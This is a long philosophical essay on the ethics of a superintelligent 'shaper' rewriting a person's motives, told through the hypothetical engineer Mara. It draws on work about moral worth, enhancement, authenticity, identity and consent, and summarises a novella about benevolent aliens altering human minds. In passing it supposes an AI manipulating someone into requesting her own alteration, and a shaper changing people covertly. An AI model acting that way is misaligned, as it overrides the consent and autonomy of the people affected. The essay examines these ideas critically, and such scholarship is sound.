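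The case is different if she hides a sixth defect that she would have reported before the change, because she now feels so much compassion for a colleague who would lose his job. The shaper has still done far more good than harm. But changing her motives led to people being injured who would otherwise have been safe, and they have a valid complaint even though the shaper prevented five wrongs elsewhere. If the shaper foresaw the danger and could have avoided it by giving her better judgement along with the compassion, it shares the blame. If nobody could have foreseen the danger, the shaper may owe the victims help even though it did nothing blameworthy.

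This does not automatically excuse Mara. Compassion for a colleague does not force anyone to falsify a report, and she may fully understand what the defect could do. The hard-line view holds that she is to blame, while on Mele's view her blame depends on whether she could have questioned the new feeling and put it aside.

The experiments by Phillips and Shaw suggest that people would hold both Mara and the shaper responsible. Participants blamed the workers slightly more for attacking a village that the government had not chosen, and Mara's case is similar because a shaper that wanted honesty did not choose her lie. Participants also blamed the government a good deal even when it had caused the famine by mistake. Both findings come from stories about a government that did something destructive, so people might be more forgiving of a shaper that was trying to help.

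The shaper may still have the right to criticise Mara even though it helped make her who she is. Cyr quotes an example from Todd in which Jonas, a commander in a Nazi death camp, secretly saves as many prisoners as he can. To keep his cover, he has to send someone to watch the fence for escapes, and he picks Thomas as the guard most likely to let prisoners go. Thomas raises the alarm, and the prisoners die. Jonas gave the order, but he can surely blame Thomas. A shaper that did everything it reasonably could to make Mara honest would be in a similar position. A shaper would be less like Jonas if it knew she would hide the sixth defect and went ahead anyway, accepting the lie because the overall numbers were good. Mara could then fairly ask it to explain itself before she answered to it.

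## The moral worth of goodness that costs no effort

Even if all the credit for the report belongs to Mara, there may not be much of it. Reporting the defect would have been a struggle before the shaper changed her, but now she does it without a pang. Philosophers use "moral worth" for the credit a person earns by doing something right, which is separate from whether the act is right. Mara's report is as right as it would have been before, and it protects the product's users just as well, but it may have less moral worth because it was so easy.

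### Kant's shopkeeper and his philanthropist

The best-known case for thinking so comes from Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), usually called the *Groundwork*. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. In Kant's view, this fair pricing has no moral worth because the shopkeeper does it for the good of his business.

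Kant describes a philanthropist who has no vanity or self-interest and simply enjoys making other people happy. Kant thinks this man's kindness deserves praise and encouragement but has no true moral worth, which is hard to accept. Later, the man's own sorrow leaves him unmoved by other people's troubles, but he forces himself to help them because it is his duty. According to Kant, his action has genuine moral worth only now. Kant adds that a man who is cold by temperament can, by helping others from duty, give himself a far higher worth than a good-natured temperament could.

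On a strong reading of these passages, people earn moral worth only by acting against their inclinations. This is hard to believe, because it implies that a shaper that made Mara more sympathetic would take away her chance to earn any, and that a shaper that wanted people to earn as much as possible would have a reason to make them less sympathetic.

Kant based his verdict on the argument that the good effects of a right action cannot be what makes a good will special, because other causes could have produced them all. The shaper, for example, could have fixed the defect itself. Kant's reason was not that suffering is good for people. He also thought that if nature's purpose had been only to keep us alive and happy, instinct would have done the job better than reason. Similarly, an instinct to report defects might protect the public better than engineers' consciences do, but the engineers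 would lack what Kant valued.

### Sympathy that happens to be right

Barbara Herman defended a weaker reading in 1981, which *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good* examines. On this reading, sympathy is good but leads to right actions only by accident. Someone who just wants to help people might help a thief with his plans, so she acts rightly only when the people she meets happen to be doing nothing wrong. Someone who acts from duty helps because it is right to help, so it is no accident that her action is right. She may also feel sympathy, as long as the feeling doesn't decide her action.

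Philosophers disagree about how duty and feeling can combine. Ferguson's *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork* contrasts Herman's view that duty must be the primary motive with Richard Henson's view that duty must have been enough on its own to produce the action. Noa Latham argues against Herman that we cannot make sense of a person who has several motives but is moved by only one.

Whether Mara passes Henson's test depends on what the shaper strengthened. Before the change, her sense of duty was too weak to get the report written. If the shaper strengthened only her sympathy, her sense of duty is still too weak, and she fails. She may pass if it strengthened her commitment to doing right, however easy she now finds writing the report.

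Herman thinks that however regularly sympathy led to right actions, this would still depend on a lucky match between motives and circumstances. A superintelligence could arrange the match, for example by giving Mara a sympathy that never extends to thieves' plans. Her actions would then depend little on luck, but they would be right because the superintelligence cared about what is right, and she might not care about that at all. Arpaly similarly argues in *Moral Worth* that even if an invisible hand ensured that the pursuit of profit always led to right actions, the shopkeeper would still do right by accident. Someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal reads a great novel by accident in the same sense.

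Herman's view implies that people who act from duty always do what is right, but *Non-accidental rightness* argues that sincere people can be wrong about what their duty is. Arpaly's example of someone who does the right thing from duty but deserves no credit is Ron, a Jewish extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He wants to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do right. The shaper could put Mara in a similar position by making her certain that she must report defects because the firm's founder would have wanted it. She would then be doing what she took to be her duty, but for a reason unrelated to anyone's safety.

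Arpaly concludes that a person deserves praise for a right action when she does it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not she recognises them as moral reasons. Huckleberry Finn thinks it wrong to protect Jim, but he deserves praise if he does it because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself. He would not deserve it if he were merely squeamish. On this view, sympathy can be the right motive, and Mara's report has moral worth if she makes it because the defect could hurt people.

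Arpaly is suspicious of people who are in love with the idea of being moral. Flaubert's Madame Bovary throws herself into charity after an affair ends and loses interest when the next lover comes along. If Mara reported the defect mainly because she enjoyed her new image of herself as an honest woman, she would deserve less praise than if she had done it out of concern for the users.

### A will that never feels duty as a constraint

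Kant thought that goodness could be effortless without being inferior. He held that the word "ought" expresses how moral laws relate to a will that might not follow them. God's will, or any "holy will", necessarily wills what is good, so the same laws apply to it but never feel like commands, and "ought is here out of place". Such a will has nothing to overcome, yet Kant plainly does not think less of it than of the grieving philanthropist. Duty involves constraint for human beings because we are imperfect, so a superintelligence that reshaped us could claim to be curing that imperfection.

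Mara's new ease would not be enough to give her a holy will, which only the thought of what is good can determine. If the shaper has just made her less interested in money and fonder of strangers, her inclinations still move her, though now toward better actions. She might also give in to some other temptation the shaper did not foresee, which a holy will could never do.

It would be hard to check which kind of will Mara had. Kant thought no example could prove that the moral law alone had moved someone, because a hidden fear of disgrace might also have influenced them. A superintelligence that could read Mara's motives might do better, but her colleagues would see only an engineer who files her reports.

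### Aristotle's virtuous person and Foot's two kinds of difficulty

Aristotle's ranking of people seems to reverse Kant's. Suppose two officials refuse a bribe. One badly wants the money but masters the desire, while the other does not want it and is glad to refuse. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats the first as self-controlled and the second as virtuous, and thinks the virtuous person is better. He says nobody would call a man just if he did not enjoy acting justly. By this standard, Kant's philanthropist becomes a worse person when grief takes away his pleasure in helping, unless the change is temporary.

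An untroubled Mara could therefore be better than a Mara who filed the same report after overcoming her greed. But Aristotle also requires a virtuous person to know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a settled character. The shaper might give Mara all of that overnight, but not the practice of doing just things, which is how Aristotle thought people become just. He did not need to ask whether that practice matters in itself or only because humans have no quicker way to form a character.

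Kant and Aristotle each seem right about some cases. In her essay *Virtues and Vices* (1978), Philippa Foot explained why by asking what makes it difficult for a person to act well. If a woman finds it hard to return a lost purse because she is poor, her circumstances create the difficulty, and she shows more virtue by returning it. If she finds it hard because other people's money always tempts her, the difficulty comes from a lack of honesty. She does well to resist, but she shows less virtue than someone who would never consider keeping the purse.

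Foot's distinction applies differently to Kant's two men. Sympathy is part of the virtue of charity, so the man who is cold by nature lacks some of that virtue, however dutifully he behaves. Grief is a circumstance that would make kindness difficult for almost anyone, so the philanthropist who helps despite it needs more virtue than he did when he was happy. The line between circumstances and character is not always sharp, since years of poverty might make someone greedy.

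The distinction implies that removing Mara's difficulty could make her better or worse. If she wants the bonus for a more expensive car and the shaper weakens that desire, she loses nothing she needs to be honest. But suppose the bonus would pay for her mother's operation. A good daughter would report the defect and find it painful. If the shaper spared Mara that pain by making her care less about her mother, its absence would be a fault in her.

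### Smart's argument from temptation

If being good requires overcoming something, then Mackie's people who always choose the good might not count as good. Ninian Smart defended a view of this kind against Mackie and Flew in *Omnipotence, Evil and Supermen* (1961). He argued that we call people good because of how they deal with temptations, so if God had built people whom nothing could tempt, we could not call them good in the usual sense.

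Smart's argument works best for virtues such as courage, since nobody can be brave where nothing is dangerous. But the danger is in the world, and a brave person does not also need a strong desire to run away, just as an honest person does not need a desire to lie. We think no less of someone who has never wanted to poison a colleague. Smart's argument requires inner temptation to be part of goodness, whereas examples like courage require only difficult circumstances. God could have left the dangers and the bonuses in place and made people who respond to them well.

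The argument is also awkward for theists, who usually say that God is good and cannot be tempted. Smart could reply that "good" means something different when we apply it to God. That reply does not help with the saints in heaven, who are supposed to be human, good and unable to sin.

Even if Smart is right about the word "good", Mackie could use another one. He could call people "benign" if they care about one another and never do wrong, whether or not anything tempts them, and then ask why God did not make everyone benign. Smart could answer that good people are more valuable than benign ones, but he would need to support this with an argument about value, not just facts about how we use the word "good".

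The problem about language is smaller for Mara than for Mackie's people, because she knows what it is like to want the bonus and lives among people who still want theirs. When her colleagues call her honest, they are contrasting her with engineers who would have kept quiet, so the word keeps its usual meaning.

### Whether a shortcut cheapens the achievement

A separate worry concerns how she became honest. Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, imagine two women who want to improve. Alison and Beth both lose their tempers, hold grudges, and cheat on their taxes and their partners. Alison spends years working on her character. Beth can't be bothered, so she takes a pill that gives her exactly the same beliefs and dispositions, and they last just as long. The argument that Beth's improvement is worth less runs like this:

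1. When someone achieves a moral aim by using an enhancement, this undermines her achieving it through substantial effort and ability of her own.
2. The value or praiseworthiness of a moral achievement depends on such effort and ability.
3. So using an enhancement undermines the value or praiseworthiness of the achievement.

Gordon and colleagues think the first premise is true of enhancements that produce the whole change themselves, as Beth's pill does, but false of those that only help a person change. They discuss a trial in which smokers took psilocybin, the drug in "magic" mushrooms, as part of a programme to help them quit. Some gained new insights into why they smoked, but they still had to act on them. There are also mixed cases. If a man with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) takes medication that prevents his violent outbursts, he cannot take much credit for being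 calmer, but he can for how he uses the chance to think.

Beth at least chose to improve. If the shaper rewrote Mara without her asking, becoming honest was not her achievement, so its ease took no credit away from her. Whether Mara deserves credit for her report is a separate question.

*Enhancement and desert* (Douglas, 2018) argues that effort adds nothing to what a person deserves when there is no more reason to make it than not. In one example, two scientists, Kerr and Lester, make the same discovery with the same software, but Kerr has asked a colleague to put bugs in her copy as an extra challenge. Anyone who thinks Kerr deserves more praise may be treating her pointless effort as evidence that she would have worked that hard if she had needed to. If so, what matters about Mara is how much she would have given up to report the defect, and an easy report is little evidence of that.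 A shaper that had only weakened her greed might have left her unwilling to make any real sacrifice for the users.

Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt (2019), in *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement*, base praise on costly commitment rather than on effort alone. The person must act voluntarily, and the praise she deserves then depends on how costly and how strong her commitment is, multiplied by the value of what she is pursuing. A huge sacrifice to count blades of grass therefore earns very little praise. The costs can include effort, time, money and lost opportunities. Past effort counts too, so an athlete who wins easily after years of training can still deserve praise.

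On this account, someone who takes a drug to make herself train harder may deserve as much praise as someone who relies on willpower, because taking it can show how committed she is. But if a coach puts the drug in the team's breakfast, taking it shows nothing about the athletes' commitment. Mara is in the athletes' position if the shaper changed her without asking.

She still gives up the bonus. Whether this is much of a cost when she no longer cares about money depends on how we measure costs. She hardly minds losing it, but she could have done a lot with it. Maslen and colleagues count material goods and lost opportunities as costs, so they can give her some credit for the sacrifice even though it didn't hurt. Gordon and colleagues apply the same idea to Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a man choosing between joining the French Resistance and staying home to care for his mother. He might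 decide instantly and without effort, and still deserve praise for what he gives up.

### How people judge effort

Experiments suggest that people give less credit for moral improvement that comes easily. Gordon and colleagues describe a 2024 study of laypeople in Germany by Lucas, Douglas and Faber. It compared good deeds by people who had undergone moral bioenhancement with similar deeds by people who had improved in traditional ways, such as moral self-education. The imaginary enhancement devices included a surgically implanted "moral pacemaker" and a television set that improved viewers subliminally.

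Participants thought the enhanced people deserved less praise. The main reason appeared to be that these people had put less effort into becoming better, as distinct from the effort of doing a good deed. A dislike of bioenhancement as such did not seem to be the cause. Gordon and colleagues object that the devices are unrealistic because they improve people without any effort on their part. That makes the study less relevant to drugs people might actually take, but more relevant to a superintelligence that rewrites someone overnight.

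Douglas describes earlier studies by Faber and collaborators that found the same pattern outside morality. When someone succeeded at a demanding mental task with the help of a drug, people thought the success less deserved and attributed it less to that person. Effort may not explain every such reaction. *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally* describes an experiment about a 13-year-old bully who joins a four-week programme to increase his empathy. Some participants read that the programme used a daily pill, others that it used a daily video game, and all read that it was safe and effective. Neither method seems to demand much struggle, yet according to the paper, the means matter to people.

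Inner conflict can also increase praise, at least among adults. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom reported in 2016 that adults gave more moral credit to a character who did right after wanting to do wrong than to one who had only good desires, which roughly fits the strong reading of Kant. Young children preferred the character with only good desires, which is closer to Aristotle's view.

These findings show how people praise others, but not whether they are right to praise that way. Struggle is normally good evidence that someone cares about doing right, and people may keep relying on it even when it is weak evidence. Researchers could test this by telling participants that the enhanced person would have made any effort the good deed required. If participants then praised her as much as someone who had struggled, they would be treating effort as a sign of commitment, as Douglas suggests.

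### Mara without a pang

Whether Mara's report has moral worth depends partly on what the shaper changed to make it easy. The shaper might have increased her sympathy for the people who use the product, or her commitment to doing what is right.

| View | More sympathy | More commitment to doing right |
|---|---|---|
| Kant, on the strong reading | No moral worth | No moral worth, because she has nothing to overcome |
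| Herman | Good, but no moral worth | Moral worth |
| Arpaly | Moral worth, if the danger to users moves her | Moral worth, if she is right about why she should report |
| Aristotle | Not yet virtue, unless she also chooses honesty for its own sake | Virtue, if her character is settled and she is glad to report |
| Foot | No less virtue for being easy, if she still cares about what she gives up | The same |
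| Maslen and colleagues | Some praise, for giving up the bonus | The same |

If the shaper only reduced her interest in money, her reporting the defect has less moral worth on several of these views, because no good motive has replaced the greed. She might report it merely because that is the firm's procedure, as the shopkeeper charges fair prices because it pays.

Only the strong reading of Kant gives a shaper a reason to keep honesty difficult, and even that reason might not be decisive. Gordon and colleagues find it plausible that no one should die or be mistreated while Alison slowly improves herself. They suggest that choosing the slower route to make oneself more praiseworthy might even be a kind of moral narcissism. A shaper that left Mara greedy so that she could earn more credit would expose the product's users to the risk that she would fail.

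## Changing someone who already exists: consent, authenticity and identity

The risk to the product's users is a reason to change Mara, but she can refuse, unlike someone who has not been created yet. If she is changed deeply enough despite refusing, the person who refused may no longer exist to object.

### Being true to oneself and making oneself

People often worry that changing someone's mind from outside would make her inauthentic, but "authentic" can mean two things. On one view, each person has a self she did not choose, and she is authentic when she discovers it and lives by it. On the other, nobody has a finished self to discover, and a person is authentic when she decides what to become.

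If authenticity means being true to one's original nature, whether the shaper makes Mara less authentic depends on what that nature was. Weakening her greed might restore her true self if she picked it up from an ambitious boss, but it would make her less authentic if she had always been greedy. If authenticity means making oneself, it depends on who decided on the change. A naturally greedy Mara who takes a drug to become less greedy is making herself, but if the shaper alters her while she sleeps, the change is the shaper's work, even if it suits her nature perfectly.

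Anyone who favours the given self has to say what it consists of. Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, describe two main camps, one that locates the deep self in what a person desires or cares about and another that locates it in her judgements about what is worth doing. If Mara cares most about the bonus but judges that safety matters more, the first camp would say her deep self favours the bonus, and the second would say it favours safety.

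Self-making has a different difficulty, because a person needs some capacity to do it with. In *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, the philosopher Eleonore Stump (1988) imagines that the biblical Tamar, whose half-brother Amnon rapes her, has a son who looks just like him. Tamar wants to cherish the boy, but his face revolts her, and on one bad day she hits him. Afterwards she can tell herself that she loves him and lost control, or that she really hates him. Stump thinks Tamar can choose which of these desires to identify with, and that her choice will affect the rest of their life together. But Tamar has to use her own reasoning, good or bad, to make that choice, and Stump thinks she would not be a person without it. On this account, a shaper could change many of Mara's desires and still leave her able to decide which to accept, as long as it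 did not take over her reasoning.

### Whether Mara would survive

Psychologists have asked people which mental changes would turn someone into a different person. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five studies in which participants imagined a brain transplant that destroyed one mental faculty, a pill that altered one, a soul that moved to a new body, a reincarnation, and an old friend who had changed over the years. In every study, participants treated moral traits such as honesty and compassion as more important to identity than any other part of the mind, including memory. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *The essential moral self*, records a successful replication in 2025. According to Levine's *the self is moral*, people also say they would turn down a pill to improve their moral character, because taking it would mean abandoning their selves.

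Crutchfield's *Moral Enhancement Can Kill* draws an alarming conclusion from such findings. In a hypothetical case, an intervention replaces all hundred of a woman's moral traits at once.

1. Moral traits are essential to who a person is.
2. So someone who loses all her moral traits at once ceases to exist, and somebody else now has her body and memories.
3. A person who has ceased to exist has died.
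4. So the intervention has killed her.

The newcomer may remember the dead woman's childhood and believe she is the same person, but on this argument she is mistaken. Crutchfield adds that if those who carried out the intervention expected this result and had no justification for it, they committed murder.

Replacing the traits one at a time makes the case less clear. No single replacement seems to kill the woman, yet after a hundred she has none of her old moral traits. Crutchfield suggests that there may be a threshold nobody can find, or that the answer may depend on who is asking. A colleague who knew her only for her compassion might be right that she is gone, while her family are right that she is still there. She may also survive if she volunteers because she wants to be better, since that wish is itself a moral trait and can outlast the intervention. If the intervention removes that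 wish too, Crutchfield thinks volunteering is plausibly suicide.

Mara would probably still be the same person if she lost her greed overnight, because she would keep most of her other moral traits. The argument applies better to people whose moral character would have to change completely. Crutchfield quotes the obituary of a Texan called Leslie, which said his family would miss him "only for what he never did", which was being a loving husband, father and good friend. If a drug had made Leslie kind, generous and trusting, his relatives might well have thought him a different man.

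But Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue that the participants in these studies were judging how similar someone was to his earlier self, not whether he was the same individual. If Jim loses his conscience in an accident, he still owes his debts. Lithuanian has separate phrases for these two kinds of sameness. When researchers used them to ask about a man who had lost his memories, people were more willing to call him the same individual than the same in character.

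Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, tried to answer Starmans and Bloom by asking about duties. They had 290 Americans imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone close to them. When the swap had no other effect, 76% said that the patient with their loved one's brain was their loved one. This fell to 63% when both patients had lost their memories and to 51% when both had lost their consciences. When told that only one patient could live, participants were more likely to save neither if the patients had lost their consciences. Everett and colleagues conclude that people are thinking about something like identity, since we owe special duties to our mothers because of who they are. However, people may feel less obliged to save anyone without a conscience, whoever it is. The study also looked only at people who lose their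 morals, so we can learn little from it about someone who improves.

Crutchfield defends starting from popular opinion about personal identity on the grounds that nobody can observe identity directly. But Crutchfield also grants that existing theories of identity let people change dramatically as long as there is some continuity. An altered Mara would have a good deal of continuity, since she would keep her memories, her friends and most of her plans.

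Douglas thinks moral enhancement might change someone's identity only in a weaker sense, by altering characteristics that are central to how she sees herself. Even this change may give her no reason to refuse, because we have reason to preserve such characteristics only if they have value. This seems right about racial hatred, but Mara's hard-headedness about money is a less clear case, since it may also have kept her family out of debt. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* suggests asking whether a person can fit the change into the story of her life. Mara could do this more easily if she had asked for the change than if she woke up with it.

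### Improvement as becoming oneself

Other studies suggest that people see moral improvement as bringing out who someone really is. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) recruited 803 Americans to repeat two earlier experiments. Participants read about people who had changed for better or worse, such as a deadbeat parent who reformed. They used a nine-point scale to rate how far each person's new state reflected that person's true self. Changes for the better averaged 6.81 and changes for the worse 5.23.

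People also seem to expect authenticity to make them behave better. *Following one's true self and the sacredness of cultural values* (Kim, Christy and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which participants said how much money it would take to get them, or a typical person, to do things like kick a dog in the head. They named higher amounts when told to imagine the person trying to be authentic than when told to imagine the person being rational. But two further experiments, in which each participant received only one instruction, found no effect. This expectation may influence people only when they compare authenticity with something else.

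These results are compatible with the idea that moral change threatens identity. Heiphetz and colleagues (2018) cite a 2016 study in which adults thought a fictional character's identity changed more when he became worse than when he became better. According to *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, people might think this because they assume that everyone is good deep down, so they see someone who improves as moving towards her true self. However, *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that even positive moral change disrupts perceived identity more than memory loss does.

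People apparently see their own values in other people's true selves. In Lee and Feldman's second experiment, participants rated how well changes in a person reflected that person's true self. Liberals gave an average of 6.11 to changes towards liberal values, such as giving up sexism, and 4.89 to changes towards conservative values, such as becoming religious. Conservatives gave the conservative changes 6.63 and the liberal ones 5.57. A shaper that looked for Mara's true self might also find its own values there, so it should be wary of concluding that it could make anyone honest and call the result her true self.

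Another explanation, from Faraci and Shoemaker, is that people give wrongdoers the benefit of the doubt when something outside them could explain what they did. In one of their experiments, a man called Tom spits on a black man who has fallen over. On a seven-point scale, participants blamed Tom less if he had grown up on an isolated island where everyone taught him racism (5.40) than if he had learned to respect all people equally and chose racism as an adult (6.68). When Tom helped the man up instead, participants praised the Tom from the island more (5.40 versus 4.28). Mara's honesty also has an outside explanation, the shaper. But nobody engineered the change in Lee and Feldman's stories, so we don't know whether people would still see her honesty as coming from deep down.

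### Asking before and asking after

If nobody can reliably identify Mara's true self, an alternative is to ask her whether she approves of the change. Her approval afterward means little if the shaper also made her glad of the change, but it would mean more if the shaper had left her standards alone. Someone treated for a bad temper, for example, can judge the results by the values she had before.

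Getting Mara's consent beforehand avoids this problem, but her greed might make her refuse, and she may not understand what she is agreeing to. Even if she agrees to care less about money, she has not agreed to whatever else the shaper thinks would be good for her.

Gradual change would let her stop if she disliked the results. But suppose the shaper makes her 1% more loyal to the firm each month, and asks her permission each time. Each month she judges the next step by values that have already shifted, and she agrees. After 100 months she would hide any defect to protect the firm, which she would have refused to do at the start. To prevent this, the shaper could show her what she wanted at the beginning and ask why she has changed her mind. She might have good reasons, but if she could give none, the shaper should stop.

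Reversibility helps only if someone would use it, and an honest Mara is unlikely to ask for her greed back. The shaper could instead make the change wear off after three months, and renew it only if the old Mara asked for it again after reading the diary she kept during the trial. This seems a better test than the others, because she would decide by her original values and know what the change was like. But if Crutchfield is right, ending a trial that had completely replaced someone's moral traits would kill the person who had lived through it.

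The shaper could also let Mara withdraw at any time, even years later. This would help her meet Mele's condition about values that a person can shed, though the option would mean little if the shaper could remove it at will. It would also prevent the shaper from guaranteeing her choices, because she might withdraw on the day of a very large bonus. She could ask the shaper in advance to ignore any attempt to withdraw, as Ulysses told his sailors to keep him tied to the mast however much he begged. If she then tried to withdraw, the shaper would have to decide whether to follow her earlier request or her current one.

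### Stump on a change someone asks for

Stump gives a religious argument for granting such requests. Patricius, a Christian, beats his wife Monica. He believes that this is wrong and wants to stop, but whenever he is furious, his desire to hit her is stronger. He prays for God to change his will. On Frankfurt's account, Patricius lacks free will in his rages, as the unwilling addict does. If God answers the prayer, Patricius gets the will he wanted, so Stump concludes that God has established his freedom rather than violated it. Patricius is not a puppet either, because his new goodness began with his own request.

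This also explains why God does not improve everyone. Making the same change in someone who had not asked for it would go against what he wanted, and Stump thinks the resulting goodness would not be his. Even a person who asks may not want the whole change at once. Augustine prayed for sexual self-control but silently added, "But not yet." Granting it immediately would have overridden what he wanted. Similarly, Mara might sincerely want to become honest, but only after she gets this year's bonus.

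A shaper could abuse this argument by first making people want to change. Stump answers that a desire about one's own desires has to come from one's own reasoning. In her view, you can still accept or reject a thought that someone occasionally puts into your mind, but if he supplies all your thoughts, you are his puppet and no longer a person. This doesn't cover a subtler manipulator, who changes how convincing certain reasons feel and leaves the reasoning to you. An AI that can out-argue champion debaters might be able to get Mara to request the change without touching her brain.

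Libertarians have a further worry about the argument, though Stump says it works even if freedom is incompatible with determinism. If God makes Patricius's new desire irresistible, he can no longer choose to hit Monica. At best, his restraint is then free because he freely asked for it, so the freedom of all his later restraint depends on a single prayer.

Many people neither ask for improvement nor refuse it. In later work, Stump describes a state of "quiescence", in which the will is neutral before it turns to the good. King (2020), in *The Moral Tug*, objects that a working conscience already pulls a person towards the good, so her will is not neutral. Even if such a state exists, it would be a dangerous model for a shaper, because having no opinion about a treatment does not amount to permitting it. Mara, for example, may have no opinion because she has never heard of the treatment.

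Stump accepts that the argument also applies to evil requests. While watching newsreel footage of the destruction of Poland, the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels noticed his resolve weakening and told his heart to be hard. Stump argues that God could have hardened it without violating his free will, because Goebbels wanted this. If exhaustion had instead led him to send the Poles food, he would have been acting against his own convictions, and Stump doubts that this would have made him a better man. But the Poles would still have had the food, and Stump's account of how to respect a person's will leaves open how much doing so matters when he is a danger to others.

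### Changing people without asking

Persson and Savulescu argue for compulsory moral enhancement because they think modern technology threatens humanity with catastrophe, and the people most likely to cause one may be the least likely to volunteer. Other writers would require enhancement only for certain groups, such as psychopaths. Crutchfield has argued that moral enhancement can work only if it is covert, and mentions drugs in the water supply as one possible method. Secrecy would stop people from avoiding the drug. It would also stop them from distrusting their new feelings, as Mara might distrust her sympathy for strangers if she knew it came from a drug in her water.

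The philosopher Vojin Rakić, who thinks moral enhancement should be voluntary, objects to a "survival-at-any-cost bias" in this debate. Covert enhancement also removes every safeguard at once, because people cannot refuse, stop or reverse a treatment they don't know about, or report its side effects. If the drug made Mara so trusting that she stopped checking her colleagues' work, nobody would think to test the water for it. Voters could perhaps approve a secret programme in advance without learning its details, but those who voted against it would not have consented. Crutchfield also thinks a compulsory programme might end the existence of a few people, even if most kept enough of their moral traits to survive. A utilitarian might accept those deaths to prevent a catastrophe, but by the usual standards of medical ethics they would be murders.

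There is some evidence about what the public would accept. In *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally*, Specker, Schermer and Reiner analysed answers from 293 Americans about a 13-year-old bully and a four-week programme to increase his empathy. Participants rated several versions of the programme from 0 to 100, and they consistently preferred the one that used a video game to the one that used a pill.

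| Question | How much higher the video game scored |
|---|---|
| Should the bully take part? | 42 points |
| Should the programme be compulsory for him? | 45 points |
| Should it be compulsory for children at risk of becoming bullies? | 27 points |
| Should it be compulsory for all children? | 43 points |
| Would society be better off if it were compulsory for everyone? | 31 points |
| Would you take part yourself? | 39 points |

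The gap was almost the same whether the bully's participation was optional or compulsory, so compulsion does not explain why people disliked the pill. But they did apply a double standard, with support for a compulsory pill about 13 points higher when the bully was someone else's child than when he was their own.

About a third of the participants who gave reasons against the programme said drugs should not be used for this purpose, and 18% said it was superficial, for example because it treated symptoms and not causes. Some also worried about the pill's safety, although they had read that it was as safe as the game. The experiment is weaker evidence about consent than about drugs, because participants were not told whether the boy agreed. People may also be warier of giving drugs to children than to adults. Specker and colleagues conclude that compulsory moral bioenhancement has no public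 support. Even if a majority did approve of it, that would not mean everyone else had consented.

### The Super Happy People

*Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009) is a science fiction novella in which humans are the targets of a benevolent intervention. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children and regard this as a moral duty. The Super Happy People are far more powerful than humans, feel no pain, and find it unbearable that anyone else does. They propose to alter human minds so that nobody suffers. In one ending, they make the change. In the other, the humans destroy a star, killing billions of people, to cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity.

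The altered humans would certainly approve afterwards, but their approval would be weak support for the change because they could no longer suffer from regret. Consent beforehand is not much better, because the aliens negotiate with the crew of one ship, who cannot agree on behalf of billions of people and who know that the aliens are strong enough to proceed anyway. Removing one kind of pain each year would not help either if nobody was allowed to stop the process.

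The aliens could do better by switching pain off and letting any adult switch it back on. This would make the change reversible and preserve some power to refuse, though people who had never felt pain might see no reason to try it. The aliens would still have acted without asking, but they could reply that human parents don't ask their children's permission before letting them grow up with pain either. When a child is too young to decide, others choose for her even if they leave her mind unchanged.

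The Babyeaters make the humans' position harder. The crew are horrified that the Babyeaters eat their children and want to stop them, but the Babyeaters would object as sincerely as humans do to having their values changed. If a refusal must always be respected, the Babyeaters must be allowed to go on eating their children. But if good intentions and confidence are enough to override a refusal, humans cannot complain when the Super Happy People override theirs.

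A more plausible rule gives a refusal great weight when the person refusing bears the consequences, and less when other people do. Under this rule, humans could keep their own pain, but the Babyeaters could not insist on eating their children. Even then, rescuing the children would come before rewriting their parents' minds. Mara could refuse to become a kinder person, but she could not prevent someone else from testing the product.
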